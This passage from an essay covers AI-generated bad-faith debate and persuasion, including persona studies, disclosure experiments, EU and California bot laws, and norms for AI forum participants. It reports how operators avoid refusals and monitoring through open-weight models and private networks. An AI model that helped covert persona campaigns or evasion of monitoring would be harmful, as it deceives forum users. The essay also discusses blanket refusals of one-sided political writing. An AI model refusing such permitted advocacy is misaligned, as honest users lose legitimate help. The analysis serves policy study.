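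An operator can avoid both refusals and monitoring by downloading an open-weight model. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether models that run on a good home computer could hold political personas. There were eight of these, including an aggressive, condescending one on the far left and an empathetic, analytical one on the far right. Four small models wrote replies in each persona to 180 threads from r/changemyview. They answered both the original post and the comment that had won a delta, which makes

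8 × 180 × 4 × 2 = 11,520 replies.

A locally run model then scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics. The description of the persona affected the replies more than the choice of model. When the models answered a counterargument, they kept more closely to their persona's ideology and more often wrote something extreme. If that holds for local disputes, a persona would become more stubborn when arguing with Ines.

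No person rated the replies, and each was a single comment, so the study does not show that a small model could keep Ines busy for a week or pass as her neighbour. Still, it is further evidence that an operator doesn't need a leading developer's help. In a small replication of the Attempt to Persuade evaluation, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open-weight models agreed to argue for conspiracy theories between 85% and 100% of the time.

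Olejnik concludes that defenders should put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting campaigns from conversations and the infrastructure that coordinates the campaigns. A persona that never wavers on any subject might be a sign of automation.

Restrictions can still be worthwhile if they make bad-faith debate more expensive, but they deter casual users much more than organised campaigns. Suppose a restriction means that someone has to buy a £1,500 computer to run a good small model. That adds £15 per question over a hundred questions, which would deter most people with a grievance about a bus lane, but only 0.15 pence per question over a million. Even casual users may already own a suitable computer, or can rent an open-weight model from a company that does few checks on its customers.

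Some evidence also suggests that operators prefer the leading developers' models. Olejnik wrote in 2025 that no state was known to have run a significant operation on such a service, and suggested that the risk of discovery explained this. Anthropic's 2026 report counts against that explanation, because it describes operations linked to the Russian and Iranian states, some of whose operators used private networks and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude. They would have been unlikely to do this if a free model had served them as well. But many of them wanted software, planning documents and text in several languages. Someone who only wants to ask for sources needs much less, so bans are likely to deter sealioning less than they deter elaborate propaganda.

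### Norms for AI participants

A forum might want an agent that openly takes part as an AI and supplies facts or raises neglected points, provided it behaves well. Four norms would prevent most of what Graham does, though only some come from people who were thinking about AI.

| Norm | Who proposes it |
|---|---|
| Disclose being an AI | Anthropic's usage policy, the rules of r/changemyview, and EU law |
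| Claim no invented experience | OpenAI, through its ban on fake testimonials; Willison's criticism of the Zurich bots points the same way |
| Accept an answer | Claeys, writing about human questioners |
| Stop when asked | Malki, who objected that strangers are not entitled to people's attention |

An agent can accept an answer without agreeing with it. For example, it could reply that the council's report answers its question about the holidays but not the one about shop takings, and not press further. The last norm also needs a limit, because if anyone could silence an agent, a councillor could stop it from correcting a false claim. It would be better for the agent to stop addressing the person who objects but still be allowed to post a correction for other readers.

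In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) tested an agent that comes close to meeting these norms. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether hospitals and doctors should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the discussion with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. It then introduced one that nobody had mentioned, beginning "Have you considered" and adding a short explanation. It did not press anyone to respond. This resembles sealioning in form, since a stranger keeps interrupting with questions, but the bot supplied the content itself and did not ask anyone to do research.

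The researchers ran two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. In the second, they varied whether the bot appeared as a participant or a moderator and whether its name included the word "AI".

| How the bot appeared in the second experiment | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

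The AI label did not significantly change how many arguments each person raised. However, only the two moderator versions clearly increased that number compared with having no bot. The gains were also modest given that the bot introduced up to three new arguments, since people could raise their count just by discussing those.

The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in groups with a bot felt that chances to contribute were less equal, and in most versions they rated the discussion as less representative of different views. Even a well-behaved, openly artificial bot leaves people less room to contribute, and a forum full of such bots would probably be worse.

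Disclosure does not seem to make AI arguments much less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much their opinions shifted. This fits Boissin and colleagues' finding that dialogues with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human.

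A label could still help Ines a great deal, because few readers would think she had conceded if she ignored a program. The experiments measured whether labels change opinions, but for sealioning it matters more whether labels free people from the obligation to reply, and nobody seems to have measured that.

### Disclosure laws

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

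California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It covers only websites and apps with at least ten million monthly US visitors, and a clear disclosure is enough to comply.

| Law | Applies from | Would it cover a secret bot that asks Ines for sources? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Probably not, since a lost evening is hardly significant harm |
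| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Probably, if the operator counts as the system's provider |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | No, because a town forum is too small and the bus lane is not on a ballot |

Article 50 therefore fits bad-faith debate best, because it does not depend on the bot's purpose or on proof of harm. But a regulator has to find the operator, who may be in another country. None of these rules is likely to apply to Graham if he pastes in ChatGPT's questions himself. Ines would then be dealing with a person, and California's definition of a bot covers only accounts that run with little or no human involvement.

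The Act also requires a label on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception protects people who use a model to edit their own work, but it also gives an operator a reason to have someone glance at each comment before posting it.

### What broad refusals would cost honest advocates

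A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by refusing to write anything one-sided about politics. Anthropic once had a similar rule, which forbade using its products to promote a particular candidate, party, issue or position. Read literally, it would have stopped Ines from getting help with a post supporting the bus lane. By April 2026, Anthropic treated requests for campaign content as legitimate in its tests and expected its models to comply.

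A blanket refusal hurts honest advocates more than dishonest ones, because honest advocates are less likely to lie about what they want or look for a model without safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a one-sided essay about the bus lane, and 50 of them mean to use it in bad faith. If 40 of those 50 get their text some other way, the refusal stops 10 bad-faith users and turns away 950 honest people. It most hurts people like the neighbour who writes in Polish, or a residents' group facing a company with its own press office.

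Broad refusals could also tilt a debate if a model applied them unevenly. A model that helped supporters of the bus lane but lectured opponents of it would influence the town's discussion more than Graham does. Anthropic tests for this by comparing its models' responses to prompts from across the political spectrum. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

OpenAI's ban on mass-produced campaign messages is narrower, but it has drawbacks too. It rules out even an honest, openly labelled campaign chatbot that answers voters' questions. Candidates with little money might miss this more than those who can pay staff to answer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) presents the ban as a precaution while the public, policymakers and campaigns work out norms for AI in politics. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary rule, though it gets weaker the longer the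 ban lasts.

Refusing to help with deception would hinder honest people much less than refusing to write one-sided arguments. Ines can make her whole case for the bus lane without inventing forty residents, and a real bus driver does not need a false biography. A model that refused only deceptive requests would still write Graham's polite questions, so the forum would have to limit how often he can ask them.
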